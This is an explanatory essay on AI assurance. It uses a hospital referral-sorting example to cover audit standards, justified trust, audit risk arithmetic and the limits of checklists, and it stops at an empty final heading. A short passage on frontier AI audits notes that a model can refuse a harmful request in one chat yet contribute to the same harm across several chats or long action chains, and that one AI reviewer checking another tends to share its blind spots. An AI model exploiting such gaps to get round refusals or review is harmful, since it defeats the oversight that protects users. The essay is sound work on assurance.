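# Expert judgement and justified trust in AI assurance

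## What an assurance engagement is and when trust in it is justified

AI assurance is the work of examining an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting a conclusion on which other people can rely. An assurance engagement is a single piece of such work, with particular readers and a stated conclusion. The idea comes from financial auditing, where an outside accountant checks a company's books so that investors don't have to. In AI, assurance ranges from measuring how often a model makes mistakes to inspecting how a company documents its data. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports that Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told a conference of accountants that the term has no fixed definition yet.

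An invented example shows why someone would want an assurance engagement. Senior clinicians at a hospital read referral letters from family doctors and mark each one urgent, soon or routine. The hospital is considering buying an AI system to do this sorting. If the system marks an urgent letter as routine, a patient with an early cancer may wait months. The developer says the system is safe, and its website carries a logo with the words "Assured Safe AI". The hospital's managers cannot inspect the model, have not seen the test results, and know that the developer wants the sale.

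### Three parties and five elements

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is an international standard that accountants use to examine things other than past financial statements, such as greenhouse gas figures or compliance with a law. Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The developer (the standard's "responsible party") is responsible for the thing being examined, the assurer ("practitioner") examines it and gives an opinion, and the relying party ("intended users") acts on that opinion. The assurer cannot be the developer, a relying party or whoever commissions the work. The developer may commission the work, and may be a relying party as long as it is not the only one.

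The hospital is the obvious relying party here, and its insurer and regulator may be others. Patients are a harder case because, when many people might read a report, IAASB lets the assurer limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. A patient can therefore depend on an opinion that the assurer wrote for somebody else.

An engagement must have five elements: the three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report.

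The subject matter has to be something that an assurer can identify and measure consistently. In the hospital's case it might be the system's sorting of letters or the developer's procedures for testing new versions, and an opinion on one doesn't cover the other. The type of engagement depends on who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the assurer, usually the developer, measures the system and publishes a result, and the assurer gives an opinion on whether that result is free from material misstatement (roughly, errors big enough to change a reader's decision). In a direct engagement, the assurer also measures the system.

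Criteria are the benchmarks an assurer uses to measure the subject. IAASB considers criteria suitable if they are relevant to the reader's decision, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable, meaning that different assurers applying them would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify, so the developer's claim that its system is "safe" needs a more specific benchmark. The hospital and the developer might agree that the system should file as routine fewer than one in a hundred of the letters that a panel of consultants marks urgent. This criterion is usable but perhaps incomplete, because the overall rate would hide far worse results on letters about children, which a children's clinic would want to know about. Someone else could reasonably choose the average wait of urgent patients instead and might reach a different verdict on the same system,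 so readers must be able to see which criteria the assurer applied. Where suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the assurer can still give an opinion on that aspect, but may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole.

Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant and reliable. The two are linked, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality. IAASB generally ranks evidence from outside the developer above evidence from inside, and what the assurer observes directly above what the assurer hears about. Signed statements from the developer's managers are necessary but never enough by themselves. By these standards, ten thousand test letters chosen by the developer could well be worth less to the hospital than five hundred that the assurer drew from the hospital's own post.

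The last element is the written report. It names the criteria and the level of assurance, summarises the work, sets out who is responsible for what, and gives the conclusion with a signature and a date. The date matters because a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, and the assurer offers no view on whether the process will keep working afterwards. This is a serious limit for software that its developer updates every few weeks.

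Some related kinds of work lack one of these elements. A consultant gives advice, generally for the client's use alone. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant runs checks the parties have chosen and reports the findings without drawing an overall conclusion. A firm that runs a standard set of benchmark tests for a developer and hands over the scores is doing something closer to agreed-upon procedures than to assurance, even if the scores are useful.

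### Limited and reasonable assurance

The standard's two levels of assurance differ in how much risk remains that the assurer is wrong. IAASB defines engagement risk as the risk that the assurer gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement. For reasonable assurance, the assurer reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the assurer accepts a higher risk and does less work. For example, the assurer may test a smaller sample, rely more on questions to the developer's staff, and do little or no testing of whether the developer's internal controls work.

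The wording of the conclusion shows the level of assurance. Reasonable assurance takes a positive form, so the hospital would read that, in the assurer's opinion, the developer's statement about its error rate is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, which takes a negative form, the assurer writes that, on the basis of the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is materially wrong. Somebody who barely looked could truthfully say this, though a hurried buyer may not notice the difference. A limited assurance report therefore has to describe the assurer's procedures, ordinarily in more detail than a reasonable assurance report would, and state that the assurance is substantially lower.

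According to IAASB, neither level of assurance can ordinarily be quantified. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from just above the point where it would raise a reader's confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. (Proposals for auditing the most capable general-purpose models use a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels.) An assurer who fails to get the evidence for reasonable assurance may not relabel the engagement as limited. Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because assurers test samples, most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and gathering and weighing it requires judgement.

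### Trust and trustworthiness

So the hospital may get a careful opinion and still face a risk. Should it trust the opinion? Philosophers disagree about what trust is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes competing accounts. The distinction that matters most for assurance is between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that somebody has, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and either can exist without the other.

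The philosopher Onora O'Neill bases the account of auditing in *What makes a Good Auditor?* on this distinction. O'Neill argues that audits should be linked with trust only because a good audit can reveal who is trustworthy and who is not, and so give people reasons to trust or to refuse. Audits are often said to exist to increase trust, but an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. Surveys of public trust cannot replace audits, because they measure attitudes. In a 2007 poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures do not show whether any particular doctor or journalist is honest. Dishonesty is also hard to detect directly, because the untrustworthy have to hide it to succeed. People need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation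 that bears on the particular claim at issue. O'Neill's later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, gives the aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". By that standard, the assurance process would also succeed if it led the hospital to a well-founded decision to walk away.

Evidence cannot fully replace trust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, points out that people need trust precisely because guarantees are incomplete; if they had proof, they would not need it. Even when auditors check the accounts, somebody has to trust the auditors. Similarly, with an assurance opinion, the hospital's managers no longer have to judge a model they cannot inspect, but must instead judge the assurer, which may or may not be easier.

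*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) makes the distinction more exact for AI. In its account, a person trusts a system when they believe it will keep to a "contract", meaning a specified behaviour, and accept being vulnerable if it does not. If the person perceives no risk, there is no trust. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The statement "I trust this system" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the system is trusted to do. The hospital might rightly trust the product to spot suspected cancers but have no grounds for trusting it with psychiatric referrals.

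They then separate warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine making the system better or worse at keeping the contract, or to do so in a laboratory, and see whether the trust changes. In their example, a user trusts a model because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because big budgets pay for both, but this user would go on trusting the model if it got worse. The trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model performs well.

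### Justified trust and asserted trust

The phrase "justified trust" entered British AI policy with *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), in which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, set out how a market in AI assurance services might grow. The roadmap adopted the accountants' five elements and made justified trust their purpose. Trust is justified when people trust a system that is trustworthy. They are exposed to harm if they trust one that isn't, and organisations leave good technology unused if trustworthy systems aren't trusted. The CDEI argued that organisations have to solve an information problem, which is finding out reliably whether a system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is getting the evidence to other people in a form they can use. It also worried about "ethics washing", in which companies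 buy assurance mainly for their reputation.

Industry writers now list justified trust among the aims of AI assurance, as in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*. In 2025 the government published a second roadmap, on the quality of assurers.

However, the CDEI's formula requires only that trust and trustworthiness be present together, so it would count a hospital's trust in a good system as justified even if the hospital bought the system only because of its branding. Jacovi and Miller's causal test would rightly exclude this case. Justified trust is better defined as trust that rests on good reasons to think that the trusted party or system is trustworthy in the respect that matters. Under this definition, justified trust can still be mistaken. If a competent assurer examines the system thoroughly but misses a rare fault that no sensible test would catch, the hospital was justified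 in relying on the assurer's opinion, even though some patients are harmed. That seems right, since even reasonable assurance leaves some risk.

Asserted trust is trust that somebody claims or requests, through a label, certificate or statement, when the relying party has nothing to check and no good reason to defer to the issuer. The logo on the developer's website is a clear case if it doesn't link to any further information. The hospital cannot learn from it whether anyone examined the system, who did so, which version they examined or what criteria they used. To apply the test from the interface example, suppose that the developer releases an update that misses twice as many urgent letters. The logo would stay on the website, and any confidence that depended on it would be unchanged.

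Under IAASB's rules, an assurer may use a symbol if a written report is readily available alongside it, for instance through a link. Suppose the hospital's managers follow such a link and find a reasonable assurance opinion on the one-in-a-hundred criterion. The report names the version tested, explains that the assurer drew the letters from three hospitals, and notes that too few were about children to support any conclusion about that group. The managers can now see the reasons for the opinion and the cases those reasons don't cover. If their hospital treats mostly children, they should not rely on it. Warranted trust also requires that a worse version of the system would have led to a different report, which is probably true here.

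Most relying parties will trace little of this themselves. A manager may have no way of telling whether five hundred letters are enough, and a patient will never see the report. Jacovi and Miller allow for trust "by proxy", where non-experts base their trust on an expert's opinion. This trust is warranted only if both the system and the evaluation are trustworthy. An evaluation is trustworthy in this sense if a system could pass it only by being able to keep the contract. They leave aside what makes an expert trustworthy, as a question about trust between people.

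The question is pressing because rules cannot settle much of what people want to know about AI. The CDEI says assurance can check whether a system performs, check whether it complies with regulations, or assess more open-ended risks. Assurers can use performance tests for the first task and work from the requirements to check compliance. For open-ended risks, the CDEI argues, assurers cannot rely on rules and regulations to ensure that a system is trustworthy, and need to use more individual judgement. Its example is whether a particular decision by an AI system is fair in a specific context. Mathematical proof works well when an assurer can measure the subject objectively, but fails when the subject is ambiguous or uncertain.

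Sooner or later, the hospital will see two patients with the same symptoms, one whose doctor writes long, worried letters and one whose doctor writes three lines. Suppose the system marks the first urgent and the second routine. It may still comfortably meet the one-in-a-hundred criterion and break no regulation. The assurer has to decide whether the difference in priority makes the system unsafe, unfair, or merely no worse than the tired clinician it would replace, and then defend that decision.

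## Where judgement enters an engagement

Before the assurer has to decide about the two patients, the assurer has already made many smaller decisions that no rule settled. These include agreeing to take the job, deciding what counted as "the system", and choosing the letters that revealed the pair. An equally careful assurer might have chosen different letters and never found the problem.

### Judgement, scepticism and the written record

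The IAASB defines professional judgement as "the application of relevant training, knowledge and experience", within assurance and ethical standards, to make informed decisions about what to do in a particular engagement. Engagements vary too much for a standard-setter to foresee every situation, so the assurer remains responsible for choosing procedures that meet the standard's objectives. In exceptional cases, the assurer may replace a required procedure that would not achieve its aim with one that would.

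Professional scepticism is an attitude that combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement, and critical assessment of evidence. It doesn't require the assurer to assume that the developer is lying. The IAASB lets assurers accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and does not expect them to disregard a developer's past honesty. But believing that the developer is honest doesn't justify being less sceptical. If a friendly engineer quotes an error rate, the assurer should still ask to see the letters it was calculated from.

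The assurer must also write the reasons down. An experienced assurer with no previous connection to the engagement must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found, and which significant judgements led to the conclusions. This is a weaker test than replication, since the second assurer has to be able to follow the reasoning but need not agree with it. If information conflicted with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the file must show how the assurer dealt with it. IAASB also forbids assurers to use professional judgement to justify a decision that the facts and evidence do not otherwise support, so an assurer cannot justify a decision by citing experience alone.

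### Accepting the work and drawing the boundary

Suppose the developer wants a limited assurance report within three weeks for its sales page, and proposes to leave out letters about children. Under IAASB's rules, the assurer may accept only if they have no reason to doubt their independence, the team is competent, they expect to get the evidence, and the engagement has a "rational purpose". To judge the purpose, the assurer considers what the developer is leaving out and why, who chose the criteria, and whether the developer wants to attach the assurer's name to the product inappropriately. If the developer's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible, the assurer must refuse the job unless the law requires it. The developer might have a good reason to leave out letters about children, such as there being few of them, or it might be hiding a known weakness. The assurer has to judge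 which is more likely before seeing much evidence.

The assurance provider must also judge how much of the system to examine. At the hospital, a clerk scans each letter, one program turns the image into text, the model scores its urgency, a threshold converts the score into a category, and a clinician can overrule the result. An opinion on the model alone could be accurate but of little use if the scanner drops second pages. The developer controls the model, while the hospital controls the scanning and perhaps the threshold, so responsibility is split between them. Frank De Jonghe, a partner at the accounting firm EY, told a conference panel described in ICAEW's *How assurance helps to support AI adoption* (2025) that users need to know the "handover points", meaning who takes care of which risks and at what stage.

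If the engagement covers only part of a larger subject, IAASB suggests that the assurer consider whether information about that part will meet readers' needs, and whether the developer is reporting on a favourable part while omitting a more significant one with worse results.

The hospital and developer have agreed on the one-in-a-hundred limit, but this does not settle the criteria, because consultants disagree about which letters are urgent. A letter could count as urgent when two of three consultants say so, or when any one of them does. The second rule brings in more borderline letters, which the system is more likely to get wrong, so the same product could pass under one rule and fail under the other. IAASB normally presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised expert body with an open process. Criteria written for a single engagement get no such presumption,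 and ideally the intended readers would confirm that these criteria suit their purposes. Deciding how much weight to give relevance, reliability and the other qualities of good criteria also takes judgement. A majority vote probably gives more consistent results, but a patient might well prefer the more cautious rule.

### How large an error matters

An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions readers make based on the information. Materiality is therefore a judgement about other people's decisions. Suppose the developer reports an error rate of 0.7% and the assurer finds 0.9%. The true rate is more than a quarter higher than the reported one, but the hospital would probably buy the system either way because both rates are under its limit. If the true rate were 1.1%, it would exceed the limit, and the developer's error would be material.

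Whether a misstatement is material depends only partly on its size. The IAASB's qualitative factors include whether the misstatement was intentional, how many people it affects and whether it involves a breach of the law. If the developer knew that the rate was 0.9% and published 0.7%, the hospital would have good reason to doubt everything else in the sales pack. Small errors can also add up to a material one, so the assurer may plan the tests around a stricter figure than the one used to judge materiality. Materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because readers need the same information in both cases, although an assurer doing limited work is more likely to miss a serious error.

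De Jonghe advised users to care most about false positives and false negatives. The two kinds of error have different consequences. For the hospital, marking a routine letter urgent wastes a clinic appointment, while marking an urgent letter routine may lead to a patient's death. Somebody has to decide how many wasted appointments are acceptable to prevent one delayed diagnosis, and no assurance standard specifies that number.

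In one of the IAASB's examples, an assurer examines whether a hospital emergency department provides value for money. The department meets three criteria and narrowly misses a fourth. In another example, an organisation complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks one. In both cases, the assurer must use judgement to reach an overall conclusion. The number of provisions met is little help in the second case until the assurer considers the purpose of the one that was broken.

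### The audit risk model

Financial auditors often plan their testing with a formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk, the financial auditor's equivalent of engagement risk. It is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on a statement that is materially wrong. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that the statement would be materially wrong without any checks. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the developer's own checks would fail to prevent or correct such an error in time. Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the assurer's tests would then miss it. The assurer directly influences only DR, so the useful form of the equation is DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR).

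For the hospital system, the assurer might set inherent risk at 0.8, because referral letters vary widely in style and quality. They might set control risk at 0.5, because the developer tests every new version but only on letters from one region. With a target audit risk of 0.05, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125.

The assurer can convert that figure into a number of letters to test. In the simplest test, the assurer draws urgent letters at random and passes the system only if it misfiles none of them. If the true error rate is exactly one in a hundred, the chance of seeing no error in n letters is 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 0.125 at 207 letters. If one referral in five is urgent, the assurer needs more than a thousand letters to find 207 urgent ones. A sample of five hundred would contain only about a hundred urgent letters, and finding no errors in those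 would still leave detection risk at about 0.37 and audit risk near 0.15.

Anyone with a calculator will get the same answers from the same inputs. The inputs are another matter:

| Assurer's view | IR | CR | Highest DR | Urgent letters to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 207 |
| Letters are easier to sort than they look | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 161 |
| Developer's checks deserve no credit | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 276 |
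| Assume the worst on both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 299 |

Nobody has measured the 0.8. The IAASB names the same three components of risk in its assurance standard but does not multiply them, and it calls the consideration of risk a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". An assurer who is short of time can lower the estimate of inherent risk to 0.5 and need 46 fewer letters. An optimistic estimate of inherent risk is harder to catch than one of control risk, because an assurer who gives reasonable assurance and relies on the developer's controls must test that they work.

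The multiplication can also mislead. It is correct if detection risk means the chance of missing those errors that have already slipped past the developer. Assurers who estimate each risk separately are in effect treating the two sets of checks as independent, and they may not be. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that an AI system and an AI auditor both miss a fault, and it works for any pair of checks. If one misses with probability p and the other with probability q, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss with probability

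pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose the developer and the assurer both test mostly on neatly typed letters, and this produces a correlation of 0.2 between their misses. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.125, the chance that both miss rises from 6.25% to about 9.6%, and audit risk rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Once the hospital holds a clean opinion, its risk is higher than 5%. On the assurer's own figures, in a hundred such engagements 40 statements would still be wrong after the developer's checks, and the assurer would miss five of them. If all 60 sound statements pass, the assurer would issue 65 clean opinions, and five of them, or nearly 8%, would be wrong.

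The model also leaves out false alarms. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, well within the criterion, would still misfile at least one of 207 urgent letters about a third of the time, and so fail the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to include a false-flag rate when someone has measured the auditor's performance, which seems sensible. The formula is a poor measure of how confident a reader should be, but it is still useful for planning, because the assurer has to state their assumptions to use it and can see which ones most affect the amount of work.

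### Choosing tests and weighing the results

IAASB lists seven kinds of procedure: inspection, observation, confirmation, recalculation, re-performance, analytical procedures and inquiry. At the hospital, the assurer could run old letters through the system again, watch how often clinicians overrule it, or ask family doctors whether any of their urgent patients had to wait. A checklist could include all seven procedures without showing which would expose this system's faults. The 207 random letters will also include few examples of some kinds of case. If one urgent letter in fifty is about a child, only about four of the 207 will be. An assurer who knows referrals might therefore add a batch of very short letters, or letters from locum doctors, where they would expect trouble. They should also be careful how much of the plan they share, since a developer who knows the details can prepare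 for them.

The results may then disagree. For example, the developer's logs might show an error rate of 0.6%, while the assurer finds three errors in 207 letters, or 1.4%. The difference could be due to chance, since a system with a true error rate of 0.6% would produce three or more errors in 207 letters about one time in eight. The assurer's consultants may also have been stricter, or the developer may have tested on typed letters while the hospital's are scans. IAASB requires the assurer to decide what extra work would resolve the conflict and to consider what it means for the rest of the engagement. If scans turn out to be the cause, the developer's testing was weaker than the assurer assumed, so the assurer should raise its assessment of control risk, and the sample of 207 letters was too small.

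Scepticism is hardest to maintain here, because accepting one of the explanations usually lets the work finish on time. According to the British audit policy group CPIA (2026), the UK audit regulator's 2026 review of audit quality found that the causes of poor work included over-reliance on the previous year's approach, late involvement of senior reviewers and specialists, and behavioural biases that weaken scepticism. The review covers financial audits, but an assurer returning to the same AI developer for a third year could easily fall into the same habits.

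When to stop is also a judgement. IAASB mentions several influences, including how serious a misstatement would be, how reliable the sources are and what earlier tests found. Statistics give only limited help. Suppose the assurer finds one error in the 207 letters, decides it was bad luck, and extends the sample to 360, a size that would have allowed one error if it had been planned from the start. The system can now pass with either no errors in 207 letters or one in 360, so the risk of missing an error rate of one in a hundred is about 18% instead of 12.5%. A colleague reading the file should be able to see that the sample was extended after an error was found.

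When an assurer cannot get enough evidence, they cannot form a conclusion, even if nothing bad has turned up. On fraud in financial audits, the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) makes clear that the inherent limitations of an audit do not justify accepting evidence that is less than persuasive. By the same reasoning, an assurer should not accept weaker evidence for an opinion on a model just because nobody can fully explain how it works.

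### Wording the opinion

If the assurer finds no material problem, they give an unmodified conclusion. Otherwise they judge how far the problem spreads. For a contained problem, the IAASB prescribes a qualified conclusion, which holds "except for" the matter described. If the problem is both material and pervasive, the assurer gives an adverse conclusion when the statement is wrong, or disclaims a conclusion when the evidence is missing. There is no numerical threshold for when a problem becomes pervasive. If the assurer has too few letters about children, that might justify a qualified conclusion in a report for a general hospital, but a children's hospital would need a disclaimer.

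### When an audit is right about the part and wrong about the whole

An assurer can do all of this well and still mislead the reader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses audits of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems. It uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating one part, or a simplified picture, as enough to assess the whole. It describes four ways this can happen.

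Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The auditor may be right about the system they examined and still miss a riskier one.

Configuration drift means that an audit can test the right model in a different configuration from the one in use. A model's behaviour depends on things like its instructions, filters and connected tools, and a developer can change any of these without changing the model itself. At the hospital, somebody might raise the urgency threshold in March to shorten the clinic's queue. The model would be identical to the one the assurer tested in January, but more of the urgent letters would be classed as routine.

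Safety can also be "non-compositional", meaning that safe components can make an unsafe whole. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single chat and still contribute to the same harm when a user spreads the task over several chats, or when software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. Conversely, strong controls may keep a system's risk low even when the model inside it has worrying tendencies.

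The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, much less securely. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

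They propose making the whole company the main unit of analysis, including its models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. They also want auditors to list the assumptions under which a finding about one part represents the whole. They argue from reasoning and examples and don't count how often real audits have failed in these ways, but the mechanisms are plausible, and a software update is enough to produce the drift case. They accept that company-wide auditing is hard to achieve, and it would still require a judgement about boundaries, since nobody can test every version of every model. The hospital needs to know that the version and settings in its clinic match the ones the assurer tested, but it probably doesn't need an opinion on the developer's stock of chips. The list of assumptions is therefore the more useful proposal for ordinary buyers.

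### AI tools inside the engagement

Assurers increasingly use AI in their own work. In March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published what it describes as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal over several steps with some autonomy). *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds: the tool's output may be deficient, people may misuse good output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when everyone follows it.

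Misuse is easy to underestimate. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant passages, but the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and misses other obligations. In another, an auditor treats a risk assessment tool's output as a conclusion, when the firm meant it to inform the auditor's own judgement. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* identifies misuse as the category that will take audit firms the most work. Deficient output can come from bad instructions as well as bad models. If an auditor tells a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and add up the results, the tool may make a small-scale abstraction error and overlook a weakness that several controls share.

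The FRC leaves the amount of human checking to professional judgement. A firm may review less if a tool has performed well in testing and staff know how to use it. It may also accept a tool with a higher risk of faulty output if the overall audit risk is lower than with other methods. For instance, an AI tool could read every letter the hospital received last year, although each reading would be less conclusive than a verdict from three consultants. The FRC is more cautious in its worked example about summarising board minutes, where the tool points the auditor to the important passages but the auditor still reads the minutes. Reviewers also have to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Earlier FRC guidance likewise leaves firms to judge what they should document about their AI tools.

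The FRC's guidance looks optimistic in suggesting that one language model can review another's work, and that even the same model can provide a meaningful review if the auditor gives it different instructions. Ghanem and Al-Bander give reasons to expect less, because systems that share a model family or other components tend to fail on the same cases. In their formula, n reviewers whose misses have correlation ρ are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to one and a half, and adding more never raises that figure above two. The values of ρ are assumed, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the figures. If the hospital's system and the assurer's checking tool run on the same model, both may treat a three-line letter as a sign that the doctor isn't worried. A consultant who rereads the letter doesn't rely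 on the same software, although the same letters may still be difficult for both people and models.

### Who may sign

IAASB's standard makes one person in the firm, the engagement partner, responsible for the engagement and its report. The partner must be competent in assurance and know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, but need not be an accountant if equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control apply. The partner may use outside experts, such as a machine learning specialist at the hospital, but must be involved enough in their work to take responsibility for the result. The report may not imply that an expert's help reduces the assurer's responsibility. IAASB (2026) amended its requirements on external experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

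British regulators and professional bodies apply the same principle to AI tools. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) restates that "the human auditor is always accountable", and places responsibility on firms and on Responsible Individuals, the people authorised to sign audit reports. *AI related risks in audit*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, cites a joint statement by the profession that AI tools do not diminish an accountant's personal responsibility. These rules are written for accountants, so a technology company that sells "AI audits" outside any such regime may have nobody who is similarly accountable.

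A clean opinion is informative only if the assurer would have withheld it from a worse system, which is a good reason to insist on a person. If an AI tool returns a "fail", the firm can change the instructions and run it again until it passes, with no consequences for the tool. A named partner has a reputation and perhaps a licence to lose, and the hospital can ask them to explain the decision. The partner also has formal ways to refuse, since IAASB provides for adverse conclusions, disclaimers and, where the law allows, withdrawal from the engagement. Another common reason for insisting on a person is that language models invent facts and lose detail, both of which the FRC lists among their faults. That reason is weaker because it matters less as the models improve, and on some checks a tool may already be more accurate than a tired partner.

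A signature can be a formality. A partner who signs forty AI-drafted reports a week takes the blame for errors but does little to prevent them, so the signature gives readers false comfort. The signer needs enough time and knowledge to challenge the tool's conclusions, and enough standing in the firm to refuse to sign even if that means losing the client. The hospital's managers can partly check this before they rely on the report by asking the partner what finding would have made them withhold the opinion, and who could have overruled that decision.

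## What checklists catch and what they miss

A checklist audit depends less on a partner's courage because it leaves the partner less to decide. Somebody writes a fixed list of items in advance, the assurer looks for evidence of each one, and the result is a pass or a fail. For the hospital's referral system, the list might include a description of the training data, a test report for the current version, error rates by age group, a named person who handles complaints, and a procedure for restoring the previous version. A junior member of the assurer's staff could work through it in a day or two.

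Checklist compliance means showing that each item on a fixed list is present, without judging whether the items together support the claim that matters. For the item on age groups, the developer supplies a table with a row for children, and the assurer ticks the box even though the row is based on four letters. A stricter item could require at least two hundred letters per group, but then the person writing the list has to decide that two hundred is enough for every system that will be checked against it. So a checklist still involves judgement, but its writer exercises it once, before seeing any particular system, and the assurer exercises very little.

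For many purposes, the benefits of a checklist outweigh what it misses. Two assurers using the same list should mostly agree, the work is cheap, and a hospital can compare the results of five suppliers side by side. A list also protects against forgetting, which matters more than it seems. A team that remembers each of 19 routine steps 99% of the time will still miss at least one step about one time in six, if the lapses are independent.

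### Red flags for fraud

Fraud is a hard test for a checklist because the person hiding it can read the checklist too. Auditors have long used questionnaires of "red flags", or warning signs, such as managers whose bonuses depend on the profit figure. Karen Pincus tested one in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989). 137 practising auditors judged the risk of fraud from case materials, some with the questionnaire and some without. Only one of the two cases involved fraud.

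The auditors with the questionnaire considered a fuller and more uniform set of warning signs than those without it. The two groups did about equally well on the honest company, but the auditors without the questionnaire did better on the fraudulent one.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found something similar with 69 auditors and a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Auditors who had a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who had none. When the auditors planned their tests, those with a standard audit programme designed less effective ones than those without it, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to call in a fraud specialist.

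Neither experiment shows why a list of warning signs would make people less worried. A plausible explanation is that fraud often shows up as one or two odd things, which on a long list become one or two ticks among forty reassuring blanks. A long list also looks complete, so people may stop searching when they reach the end.

The second experiment's only case was a fraud. The checklist may have made auditors worse at telling fraud from honesty, or it may have made them rate the risk of fraud lower in every case, which would have been more accurate for an honest company. Pincus's study offers weak evidence against the second explanation, because it included an honest company and the questionnaire did not improve auditors' ratings of it.

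Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better tests, but were more inclined to consult fraud specialists. A checklist may therefore do some of its harm indirectly, by reassuring auditors and making them less likely to consult a specialist who could recognise the scheme.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery is an easier setting for checklists because nobody in the operating theatre is trying to hide what the checklist looks for. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. The items include confirming the patient's identity, checking for allergies and counting the instruments. Two large studies reached very different results. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and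 Mortality in a Global Population*, followed patients at eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used records from 101 hospitals for three months before and three months after each one adopted a checklist.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
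| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths within 30 days | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The Ontario changes were small enough to be due to chance. Urbach and colleagues estimated the odds of death after adoption at 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. That range includes a fall of up to a fifth and a slight rise, but nothing close to the near-halving in the earlier study.

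Part of the difference is that the eight hospitals had more room to improve. Their death rate started at twice Ontario's, and four of them were in poorer countries where basic precautions were often missing. At the four richer sites in the 2009 study, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could have been due to chance. The study designs also matter, because neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, and some of the gain in 2009 may have come from staff knowing that researchers were watching.

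The remaining explanation is how people used the list. The eight hospitals had local teams that introduced it, trained staff and reported back on problems. Ontario's hospitals had to adopt a checklist and publish how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But a nurse can tick "team has discussed expected blood loss" without the discussion having happened. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario study, thought the most likely reason for the disappointing result was that teams had not really used the checklist.

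The data are not enough to separate these explanations, and all of them probably contributed. The Ontario figures for checklist use are the most worrying part for anyone who buys assurance, because reported compliance was almost perfect while deaths and complications barely changed.

### The Nimrod safety case

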